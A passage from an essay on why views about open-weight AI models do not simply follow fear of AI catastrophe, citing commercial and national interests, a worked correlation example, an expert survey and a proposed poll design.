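Commercial and national interests explain some positions on openness well. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that startups and researchers around the world are likely to base their AI development on open tools. Cheap models would help the startups that such firms invest in, and the United States would gain influence if those models were American. Neither reason depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

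We often can't tell whether a position on openness comes from self-interest or belief. TIME reported that Meta benefited from the improvements outsiders made to its open models, and that its leaders weren't convinced that powerful AI could pose an existential risk. Either would lead the company to publish its models, so we can't infer from that decision which mattered more.

Commercial interest also fails to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell nearly the same thing, treat open weights differently.

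### Are the exceptions just easier to notice?

A sceptic could say these explanations are unnecessary because fear predicts views on openness quite well, and we mostly hear about the exceptions. A technology founder who fears AI but defends open models gets more attention than a worried researcher who wants dangerous models kept closed, because people expect the researcher's view.

Concern about AI risk and support for restrictions on openness could easily be strongly correlated, even with many exceptions. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people are worried about AI risk. If 80% of the worried half and 20% of the other half want restrictions, the correlation (phi) is 0.6, which is strong. But 100 worried people still oppose or don't want restrictions, and 100 unworried people do want them, which is enough to supply years of articles about surprising alliances.

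Field's survey gives the sceptic some support. Experts tended to fall into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Views on when to build AGI followed this pattern, and views on openness might too, but not every belief did. For example, 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs may have welfare that people should care about, and Field reports that this view correlated little with their other beliefs. Experts already interested in safety may also have been more likely to reply.

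The correlation between fearing AI and wanting it closed can also look stronger than it is when some groups get more attention than others. Someone who heard mainly from the non-profits that asked for restrictions in 2024 would conclude that people who fear AI want it closed, even if most worried people had no firm opinion.

The exceptions show that people can fear AI and defend open models without contradicting themselves, but not how common this is. A poll of a random sample could measure that by asking each person how likely a catastrophe would be if powerful models were open, how likely if they were closed, and then whether they wanted restrictions. If the sceptic is right, the average of each person's two estimates would predict their answer about restrictions well. If most people are like Ana and Ben, the difference between the two estimates would predict it much better.
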